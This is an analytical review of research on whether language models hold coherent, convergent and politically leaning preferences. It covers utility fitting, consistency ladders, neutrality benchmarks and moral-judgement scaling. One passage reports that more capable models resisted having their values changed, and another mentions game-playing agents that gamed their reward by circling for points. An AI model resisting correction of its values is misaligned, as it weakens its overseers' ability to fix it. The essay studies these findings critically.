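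Elbouanani and colleagues argue that the source of the bias doesn't matter for their purposes, because each sentence contains the information needed to label it correctly. In their view, a model whose answer changes with the name has misread the text, even if its information about the person is true. This is a good argument when the sentence is clear, but the models had trouble labelling many of the sentences. On the leadership task, where they had to distinguish "excellent" from "good" and "bad" from "catastrophic", their average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.47. If the right label is debatable, using background knowledge to choose between two neighbouring labels is a less serious mistake.

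Most names also had little effect on accuracy. Alexei Navalny's name lowered the F1 score by 0.03 and North Korea's by 0.10, but replacing every name with "X" made no significant difference. Small shifts could still bias the results when someone uses a model to label thousands of articles and compare how the press treats two parties, because the errors would mostly favour the same side.

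## Whether larger models have more consistent and more similar preferences

Qwen 2.5 72B's political leaning changed from one task to another, which might mean that it has no settled preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that tuned models do have settled preferences, and that larger models' preferences are more coherent and more similar to one another. They base this on thousands of choices that models made between pairs of imagined events, some political and many not.

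### From choices to a scale of preferences

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or a national carbon tax in the United States. Each prompt shows two outcomes as options A and B, asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and requires a single letter in reply, so the model can't answer that it has no preference.

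Mazeika and colleagues ask the model each question 20 times, ten times with the two outcomes in each order, and treat the share of answers that favour an outcome as the probability that the model prefers it. "Prefers" here only means "chooses more often".

There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers sample about 9,000 of them. They start with random pairs and then keep adding pairs whose outcomes seem close in value and have appeared in few comparisons.

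Preferences count as coherent if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two outcomes, the model either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a model that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Suppose a model chooses a horse over a kayak, a kayak over a cloud storage account, and the storage account over a horse. These choices form a cycle, and no set of numbers can represent them because the horse would need a higher value than itself.

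If the preferences are complete and transitive, each outcome can have a number, its utility, such that the model always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Real answers are noisy, so the researchers use a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a bell curve with an average μ and a variance σ² instead of a single number. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( ( μ(x) − μ(y) ) / √( σ²(x) + σ²(y) ) )

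where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. If x has an average of 0.9, y has an average of 0.3, and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 0.6 and the probability is 73%. With variances of 0.08, the same difference in averages gives 93%.

The researchers find the utility averages and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. They then check how often the fitted utilities predict the model's choices on pairs left out of the fitting. High accuracy means that a single ranking explains most of the choices.

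### Results for 23 models

Mazeika and colleagues studied 18 open and 5 proprietary models. The more capable models chose more decisively, and their choices fitted a single ranking better. The researchers also simulated a model that picks A or B at random, as a baseline for GPT-4o's figures.

| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (share of answers favouring the preferred outcome) | 58.7% | 90.3% |
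| Choices predicted correctly by the fitted utilities | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Logarithm of the probability of a cycle | −0.484 | −1.61 |

The random model's confidence is above 50% only because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. The more common side comes up about 59% of the time on average.

Decisiveness alone doesn't show coherence, since a model could be certain about every pair and still contradict itself. To check, the researchers drew random sets of three outcomes and calculated how likely the model's choices among them were to form a cycle. They report that this probability falls sharply as models become more capable, to below 1% for the largest.

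The figures in the table don't fit that claim well. If the logarithm is to base 10, they correspond to cycles in 2.5% of the sets for GPT-4o, the most capable model in the study's comparison of similarity between models, and in 33% for the random model. Random choices should form a cycle in 25% of the sets.

Three either-or choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles. The natural logarithm would fit even worse, giving 62% for the random model. The direction of the trend is probably right, but the exact rate of cycles is uncertain.

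Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A model that follows this rule gives a 50% chance of $100 a utility halfway between the utilities of $100 and nothing. The average departure from the rule fell as benchmark scores rose, with a correlation of −87.4%.

### Benchmark scores in place of size

"Scale" in these results mostly means a model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about academic and professional subjects. This score had a 75.6% correlation with the accuracy of the fitted utilities, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation in accuracy.

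MMLU scores follow size only loosely. In the study's ranking by score, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters comes below Gemma 2 with 2 billion, and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters each rank differently. MMLU also uses the same format as the preference questions, in which a model reads lettered options and replies with a letter, so a model that handles this format badly will do poorly on both, whatever its preferences.

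Mazeika and colleagues list 33 models, more than the 23 in their main analysis, and all of them are chat or instruction-tuned versions. The results therefore can't show whether coherent preferences appear during pretraining. Developers may also have tuned the larger models differently from the smaller ones.

The list includes several sizes from the same families, such as seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A separate trend line for each family would be better evidence about the effect of size than one line through models from many developers and generations.

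### Convergence and political clustering

To compare two models, the researchers compute the cosine similarity between their utilities for the same outcomes. The similarity is 1 when the utilities are proportional, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are exactly opposed. If one model gives three outcomes utilities of 1, 0 and −1 and another gives them 0.9, 0.2 and −1.1, the similarity is 0.99. A third model with utilities of −0.2, 1 and −0.8 has a similarity of 0.33 to the first.

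Mazeika and colleagues compared 21 models and found that those with higher MMLU scores had substantially more similar utilities, including models from different developers. They call this "utility convergence". They also compared each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score, and the spread of utilities within these groups shrank as scores rose.

To study political preferences, the researchers used 150 proposals for US policy, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. They also had Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 politicians and typical party members. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the utilities of the language models and these simulated people differed most. The first direction separated left from right and accounted for 74.0% of the variation, and the second accounted for 8.8%. Most of the language models were close together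 along these two directions. The researchers connect this with earlier reports that models lean left.

The map shows less about size than the similarity scores do, because it compares models with politicians rather than small models with large ones. The distances also depend on how well one tuned Llama model imitates politicians. The utilities of its versions of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of its versions of Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. If Llama exaggerates the differences between groups, as the tuned Olmo models did in the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the politicians are too far apart on the map, and the models look more tightly clustered than they would beside real politicians.

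### What a forced choice measures

A model with no preference still has to answer A or B. Mazeika and colleagues found that even strong models sometimes give the same letter when the two options are swapped. GPT-4o tends to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". The researchers argue that this is how models express indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000.

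Averaging a model's answers over both orders of the options turns "always A" into an even split, which made the fitted utilities much more accurate for many models. Treating that split as indifference is reasonable for GPT-4o, whose answers clearly respond to the amount of money. It is less reasonable for small models, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found often just follow the label, because they would look indifferent too. Some of the rise in decisiveness with scale may therefore come from larger models reading the options rather than holding firmer preferences.

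Offering a third option, "no preference", would help tell these cases apart. Models would probably use it often, since the models Röttger and colleagues tested often avoided choosing unless the prompt pushed them to.

The measured preferences could also depend on how the questions are worded. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings, with the options given labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and with the questions placed in the middle of long software engineering logs. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. However, both models come from one developer, and none of these checks changed the meaning of the question.

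The meaning of the models' choices is ambiguous. The prompt describes the options as "observations about the state of the world", which is different from asking the model to bring one of them about. This matters most for the study's best-known result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers derived this rate from choices between reports of people being saved. A report that 100 people in some country have recovered from a terminal illness also implies that 100 people there were ill, so a model might rank two such reports differently without valuing the lives differently. The rankings can be coherent whether they reflect how the model values the lives or how it evaluates the reports as news.

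### A harder test of consistency

Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes shows little about how a model would judge new ones. They reason that if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer a better version of A to B.

They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step "ladder". A ladder about a recession, for example, would run from the deepest recession to the mildest. They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and by GPT-5.5. Each model then compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair.

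A ladder passes against a given statement if the model's win rate never falls from one step to the next. On average, 59.5% of these comparisons passed. The models ordered pairs of steps from the same ladder correctly 97.3% of the time, but were less consistent when they compared the steps with statements outside the ladder.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
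| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 (tuned) | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | |
| GLM-4.5 (pretrained) | 10.1% | |

In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle model is the most consistent with reasoning on or off, so consistency doesn't rise steadily with size. Two small open models are about as consistent as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajavi and colleagues suggest that developers may make small models more consistent by training them to copy larger ones. All three GPT-5.4 models are more consistent with reasoning, but the tuned GLM-4.5 is less consistent with it.

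These results are compatible with a cycle rate near 1% because the two measures count similar failures in different ways. If a model picks step 5 over step 4, step 4 over some statement, and that statement over step 5, its choices form a cycle and the ladder fails. Each ladder has six steps up, so if each step up had an independent 8% chance of going wrong, about 61% of ladders would pass. Slips are also more likely on a ladder because neighbouring steps are much closer in value than three outcomes drawn at random.

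The pass rate also counts a flat line as a pass. A model that always answers "A" would pass every ladder, because each step would have a 50% win rate once both orders are averaged. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the table, but its win rates are notably flat. Only 58.0% to 63.5% of its comparisons showed a statistically clear upward trend, against 77.2% for all models. Flat rates can be reasonable, because a model may prefer even a weak version of a very good outcome to a kayak, but part of the score still rewards a lack of response to the steps.

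The flaw puts the pretrained GLM-4.5, the only pretrained model in the test, at a disadvantage. Ajavi and colleagues measured it through its probabilities, which can dip by a tiny amount at any step, while the tuned models' answers were mostly all-or-nothing. Its win rates trended clearly upward in 87.4% of comparisons, compared with 79.1% for the tuned version, so its pass rate of 10.1% probably exaggerates its incoherence. The model seems to have distinguished better outcomes from worse ones well before any tuning.

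Models were least consistent on personal freedom and religion, where about 40% of ladders passed, and most consistent on life and species. This might be because training text contains a lot of disagreement on contested subjects. However, there were only three ladders on personal freedom and one on religion, so the result for religion depends on variations of a single statement.

### Whether the preferences affect a model's work

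Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The most capable models named the outcome with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking carries over to written answers, but the questions were still hypothetical.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' preferences affect their work. They first repeated the utility test on seven tuned models, using policy proposals and outcomes in which lives of people of different religions or nationalities, or of different species, were saved. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of unseen choices on average, and the choices passed transitivity checks. Qwen3.5, with 9 billion parameters, reached 93.6%, so a model evidently doesn't need to be very large to have clear rankings within narrow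 sets of outcomes.

Then the researchers asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model ranked high, and the other named one it ranked low. Other models judged the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

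The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so they were not measurably better than the others. The models could have written better entries, since those written after an appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time against entries written without one. When the promised outcome was harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no promised outcome, so the models didn't simply ignore the sponsor.

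The result shows that a coherent ranking in a forced-choice test is weak evidence of a goal that the model pursues elsewhere. It doesn't prove that the rankings are meaningless, because a tuned assistant might reasonably do equally good work whichever cause benefits.

### Why larger models might agree more

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that convergence comes from pretraining on overlapping text. Larger models learn more of what that text contains, so their judgements of events might become more alike, as their factual knowledge does. The pretrained GLM-4.5's response to better and worse outcomes is consistent with this. However, that is only one model, and models that agree a mild recession is better than a deep one may still disagree about the death penalty.

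Tuning is an equally plausible cause, since every model in the convergence analysis was tuned. Developers use similar methods and often want similar assistants, and larger models may learn more from the tuning. A modest amount of tuning can change these rankings. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,196 choices by a simulated citizens' assembly, in which AI played Americans with profiles from census data. The model's agreement with the assembly on other questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and it moved away from the cluster on the political map.

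The third explanation is that small models understand the questions less well, so their measured preferences contain more noise. If two models had identical preferences but noise made up half the variation in each one's measured utilities, their measured similarity would be only about 0.5. If noise made up 5%, it would be about 0.95. Measured preferences would therefore converge as noise fell with scale, even if the underlying preferences were the same at every size.

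The evidence supports this explanation in two ways. The fitted utilities predict smaller models' choices less accurately than larger models', as they would if the smaller models' choices were noisier. Many of the 500 outcomes also have an obvious order, so agreement on them is better evidence of reading comprehension than of shared values. For example, almost any competent reader would rank a fall in poverty above an asteroid strike.

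Experiments on open models could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could fit each model's utilities twice, on separate halves of its choices, to measure how noisy they are, and then correct the similarity scores for that noise. If similarity still rose with size, repeating the test on the pretrained versions of the same models would show whether they agreed before tuning. Using only contested policies in both tests would keep easy questions from inflating the result.

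## What stronger opinions show about neutral or wiser values

People who expect growth alone to improve a model's values may mean that larger models become more neutral, that they come to hold better values, or that their growing agreement with one another is a sign that they are approaching the truth. These claims can conflict, since a model that took the right side of every moral question would not be neutral. They also imply different changes in opinion.

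| Claim | Strength as models grow | Direction | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| More neutral | Falls on contested questions | Moves towards the centre | Rises, since the balance should survive rewording |
| Better values | Rises where the reasons clearly favour one side | Moves towards the better answer, whichever party holds it | Rises, except where a good argument ought to change the answer |
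| Agreement shows truth | Rises on questions that have a true answer | Becomes the same in models with different training text | Rises across languages and developers |

### Larger models as more neutral

"Neutral" has several meanings, which can conflict. Suppose 70% of a country's people favour a proposal. A neutral model might decline to take a side, or it might agree 70% of the time, as a randomly chosen citizen would, though opponents of the proposal could fairly complain that it usually sides against them. Stray and colleagues' standard is that both sides approve of the model equally, and Anthropic's is that the model helps both sides equally.

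Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a modest version of the claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world, and infer that larger models should exaggerate the biases in their training data less. They add that larger models would still be biased, because they would reflect the biases in their data more accurately. On this view, a large model trained on left-leaning text should lean left about as much as the text does.

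*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* offers the best evidence for the claim, using a population's answers as the standard of neutrality. Each prompt contained one Swiss member of parliament's answers to 60 political questions, and the model then predicted that politician's answer to another question, such as whether innocent people have nothing to fear from state security measures. The researchers repeated this for 192 politicians and seven such questions. They defined bias as the model's average probability of "yes" minus the share of politicians who said yes. For example, if the model averages 52% and 60% of the politicians said yes, its bias is −8 points.

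| Llama 3.1 model | Average size of bias, pretrained | Average size of bias, tuned | Correct predictions, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 12.8 | 28.7 | 64.1% |
| 70 billion | 9.2 | 9.4 | 83.9% |
| 405 billion | not tested | 5.0 | 88.8% |

The bias of the tuned models falls steeply with size. The two pretrained models differ by less than their margins of error, so most of the drop comes from the small tuned model's high bias. Large size also doesn't ensure low bias. GPT-3.5, which the study puts at about 175 billion parameters, had an average bias of 30.8.

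This task measures how well a model estimates other people's answers. Models that predicted individual politicians' answers more accurately also tended to have lower bias (correlation −0.63). A large model could therefore score well here and still lean strongly when asked for its own view, a warning given in the study. The study also measures neutrality against the Swiss parliament, so the same answers could count as biased in another country.

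When tuned models give their own opinions, the evidence mostly goes against the claim that they become more neutral as they grow. Larger models choose more decisively, and Gurgurov and colleagues found that they also move towards the libertarian left. Tests using free text mostly found no trend, while in Huang and colleagues' study of news summaries, the effect of size varied by model family. Nadeem and colleagues conclude that larger models are more consistent but not inherently more neutral. In their tests, GPT-4 kept roughly the same political position across languages, while GPT-3.5's position varied more. None of these studies found a steady movement towards the centre.

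Neutrality can also mean staying faithful to a source when the user wants a slanted account of it. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by using politically biased prompts to ask models for summaries of transcripts. The models' average neutrality score fell from 4.24 to 2.14 out of 5. In a separate comparison, Llama 3.1 70B did no better than Llama 3 8B, although its biased summaries were more polished.

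### Four sources of a strong opinion

A large model may have stronger opinions than a small one for at least four reasons, and none of them requires better values.

Smaller models may look balanced only because they understand the questions less well than larger ones do. Luca Rettenberger raised this possibility in Communications of the ACM's *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, though he said he was not sure why the smaller models in his team's Wahl-O-Mat study were more neutral.

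The training text may also favor one side. If most writers who discuss a proposal support it, a larger model will learn this more accurately and give "agree" a higher probability. Tuning can also shift a model's opinions, either by rewarding particular political answers or by teaching the model to act like a polite, educated assistant and answer political questions as such a person might. In the second case, the model could favor one side even on topics that never appeared in its tuning data.

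| Source of the strength | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Understanding the question | Strength rises equally on easy, uncontroversial questions, and the answer flips when the statement is reversed |
| A tilt in the training text | The pretrained version already leans the same way, and a model trained on other text does not |
| A learned character | The lean appears when the model answers as an assistant but not when it continues ordinary text |
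| Political content in tuning | The lean is greatest on topics that the tuning data covers |

More than one source can be at work, and a questionnaire score can't show how much each contributed.

### Larger models as holding better values

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, presents the most direct evidence that moral judgement improves with size. He used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone, and measured how far the choices of 75 model configurations were from people's. The models ranged from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. The distance D shrank with size S as

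D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to people's preferences, and the largest model should be about 56% closer than the smallest. Size explained half of the variation in distance, and the trend held after Takemoto accounted for model family and whether a model reasons at length before answering. Larger models also differed less from one another.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) had earlier found a similar trend, with exceptions within families. Llama models with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 for those with 1 to 3 billion. The benefit of size was less clear for Gemma, whose 27-billion-parameter model had a distance of 1.1, compared with 1.2 to 1.9 for its smaller models.

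Takemoto's result measures how closely models resemble a group of people, though he interprets it as the emergence of "more reliable moral judgment". If most participants saved rich pedestrians before poor ones, a model would improve its score by doing the same. A wiser judge would sometimes disagree with the majority and could explain why, but the measure would count that as an error.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes the classic argument against expecting greater ability to bring better values. Its orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A system could be very good at all of these and use them only to make as many paperclips as possible.

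Bostrom considers the objection that a clever enough agent would discover moral truths and act on them. He argues that even if such truths exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them. His thesis is about which combinations of ability and values are possible, so it doesn't rule out a link between ability and good values in the systems people actually build.

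The philosopher Peter Railton offers a reason to expect such a link. According to Dung (2024) in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Railton suggests that learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to other features may depend on each other. If so, generally intelligent systems would acquire moral abilities by default, and removing those abilities would damage their other abilities. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception.

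Dung answers that this argument rests on a confusion between moral understanding and moral motivation. A superintelligent system might write the best ethics papers in the world without caring about their conclusions. If its only goal is to make paperclips, changing that goal would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it has no reason to change. Dung also argues that reinforcement learning can make a system good at pursuing very different rewards, including badly chosen ones. For example, some game-playing programs learned to go in circles collecting points and ignored the game. He leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of real-world problems from just any reward.

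Another objection, from the mathematician Olle Häggström, is that a superintelligence would know what is right and be moved to do it if objective moral truths exist, they are knowable, and sincerely judging an act to be right always motivates a person to do it. Dung replies that the last condition is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, a philosopher who accepted that condition would conclude only that the machine had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

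By Dung's distinction, a good answer to a moral question on any questionnaire is at most evidence of understanding. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment suggests that the gap exists in current models, because their entries in a writing competition were no better when a win would fund an outcome they ranked highly.

Some evidence exists on values that matter for safety, but it is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models ranked outcomes lower if they would give an AI coercive power. But these models were also less willing to have their values changed, which is an improvement only if those values are good. When shown descriptions of futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed, the more capable models ranked those futures lower if the original preference was strong. Both results come from forced choices between imagined events.

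In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett accept that more capable models tend to match human moral intuitions better, but attribute this largely to developers' safety training rather than to intelligence itself. Across their nine studies with 3,895 human participants, people who read that an AI was more intelligent also tended to infer that it was more moral. The public may therefore assume that a large model has good values just because it is capable.

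### Agreement as a sign of truth

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons why the internal representations of different models should converge. The more tasks a model must handle, the fewer representations work for all of them. A larger model is also more likely to find the best representation, and large networks tend to favour simple solutions. They measure how similar two models are by checking whether both place the same items close together. Among 78 image models, those that handled more tasks were more alike. Language models that predicted text better also matched image models better, even though the two kinds were trained on different data.

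The last result is reasonable evidence that models are learning something about the world. But the match between language and image models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong or weak. Their mathematical argument also assumes that each kind of data contains all the information about the underlying events. They note that a picture can't easily convey a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech", the kind that matters most in politics.

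*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that finding similar structures in different models is not enough to show that they represent a shared reality. Drawing on *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a technical challenge to the original measurements, it suggests that some of the similarity may reflect chance correlations, which can arise more easily in larger models.

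Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences are more alike, but they do not say that models are converging on moral truth. They suspect the cause is overlapping training data. If so, the agreement is much weaker evidence that the shared preferences are right.

Agreement between models is more persuasive if they reached their conclusions independently, so it matters whether they also agree when they are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to benchmark questions in two collections, one covering 349 models and the other 71. Pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. In the smaller collection, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third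 of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found the same problem in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the errors of n forecasters are equally large and correlate at r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

n / ( 1 + (n − 1) r )

independent ones. At 0.77, three models are worth 1.18 independent forecasters, and any number of them is worth at most 1.3. Three people whose errors correlate at 0.2 are worth 2.1.

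Political questions have no agreed correct answers, so nobody can calculate the same figure for them. But if models share their mistakes on questions with known answers, they probably also share the slant of their sources on questions without them. If ten large models agree about the death penalty, that might amount to little more than one model's opinion.

### Facts and values in a left lean

Some people defend the left lean of many models as a side effect of accuracy. If supporters of one party more often reject an established finding, a model that states the finding will seem to favour the other party. Fulay and colleagues cite political science research on partisan differences in trust in science and susceptibility to misinformation. When they trained reward models to prefer true statements, most came to prefer left-leaning statements.

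The truth-trained models' lean was strongest on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about what is fair, and it reversed on the death penalty and taxes. Their lean on climate change did not differ significantly from their lean on the study's baseline topic. If accuracy explained the lean, it should be strongest on the most factual topics. Fulay told Communications of the ACM that even carefully chosen factual data may not be completely objective, or that training on it may exaggerate a link between truth and one side that the models had already learned.

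To find out how much of a model's political lean comes from accuracy, researchers would have to score questions of fact separately from questions of value. Evidence can settle whether a carbon tax reduces emissions, but whether lower emissions matter more than cheap fuel is a judgement about priorities. The factual questions would have to include some with uncomfortable answers for each political side. The three invented models below show why.

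| Invented model | Accuracy on facts that the left more often rejects | Accuracy on facts that the right more often rejects | Lean on value questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and impartial | 95% | 95% | none |
| Accurate with left-wing values | 95% | 95% | left |
| Partisan about facts too | 70% | 95% | left |

All three would score as left-leaning on a questionnaire that mixed value questions with factual ones, mostly about facts the right rejects. Scoring the two kinds of question separately would show that politics affects accuracy only in the last of the three. It would also limit neutrality to the value questions, because a model that gives an established fact a 50% probability to seem balanced is wrong.

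Many real statements mix the two kinds, and Fulay and colleagues point out that a factual issue can become political over time. People from both parties would therefore need to sort the statements, and the researchers should report any that the sorters could not agree on.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most basic experiment would be to train models of several sizes on the same text, with the same number of tokens, and measure their opinions before any tuning. Fulay and colleagues came close by starting from three sizes of the Pythia model, but they measured political leaning only after training the models to prefer true statements. If opinions grew stronger with size before tuning, tuning could not be the whole cause. Researchers could include easy questions and reversed statements to measure how much of the growth came from better understanding. They could then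 give every size the same tuning and see whether the larger models changed more.

A second experiment would hold size constant and vary the text. One model might learn mainly from American sources and another from Indian ones, with equal amounts of science and fiction in each. Doing this at two sizes would test whether models approach the truth as they grow. If they do, the two large models should disagree less than the two small ones, even on value questions. If models instead reflect their text, the large ones should disagree at least as much as the small ones, because each has learned its own sources better. Feng and colleagues tried a small version of this by training existing models further on partisan text, but those models already shared their original training text.

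Neither experiment would show whether a confident view is a reasoned one. A view is dogmatic if no argument could change it, however good, so someone can be 99% sure that slavery was wrong without being dogmatic. To test for dogmatism, researchers would have to give models both good and bad arguments and compare the effects. The arguments should be equally long and fluent, and people who don't know which side the study expects to win should judge their quality.

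| Invented model | Probability of "agree" at first | After a good argument against | After a bad argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and reasoned | 95% | 86% | 95% |
| Dogmatic | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Easily led | 95% | 86% | 86% |
| Unsure and reasoned | 60% | 33% | 60% |

The first three models have equally strong opinions at the start, so researchers could not tell them apart with one questionnaire. In the top and bottom rows, the good argument divides the odds of "agree" by three. This lowers the probability of "agree" by only 9 percentage points for the confident model, but by 27 for the unsure one. Researchers should therefore compare changes in odds, because changes in percentage points would make every strong opinion look resistant to argument.

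The bad arguments are essential because models also respond to things that aren't reasons. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, replacing the politicians' real answers with random ones sometimes reversed the direction of a model's bias, even for the 405-billion-parameter model. The last example in the prompt was especially influential. Each topic should also have arguments for both sides, since a partisan model might accept every good argument for its own side and reject those for the other.

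Dogmatism is also harder to test for in larger models, because their training data probably included most well-known arguments. Such a model may keep its opinion after a familiar argument because it has already taken that argument into account, which would look just like dogmatism. Researchers could avoid this problem by presenting evidence no model could have seen, drawn from invented cases such as a fictional town that has tried a policy.
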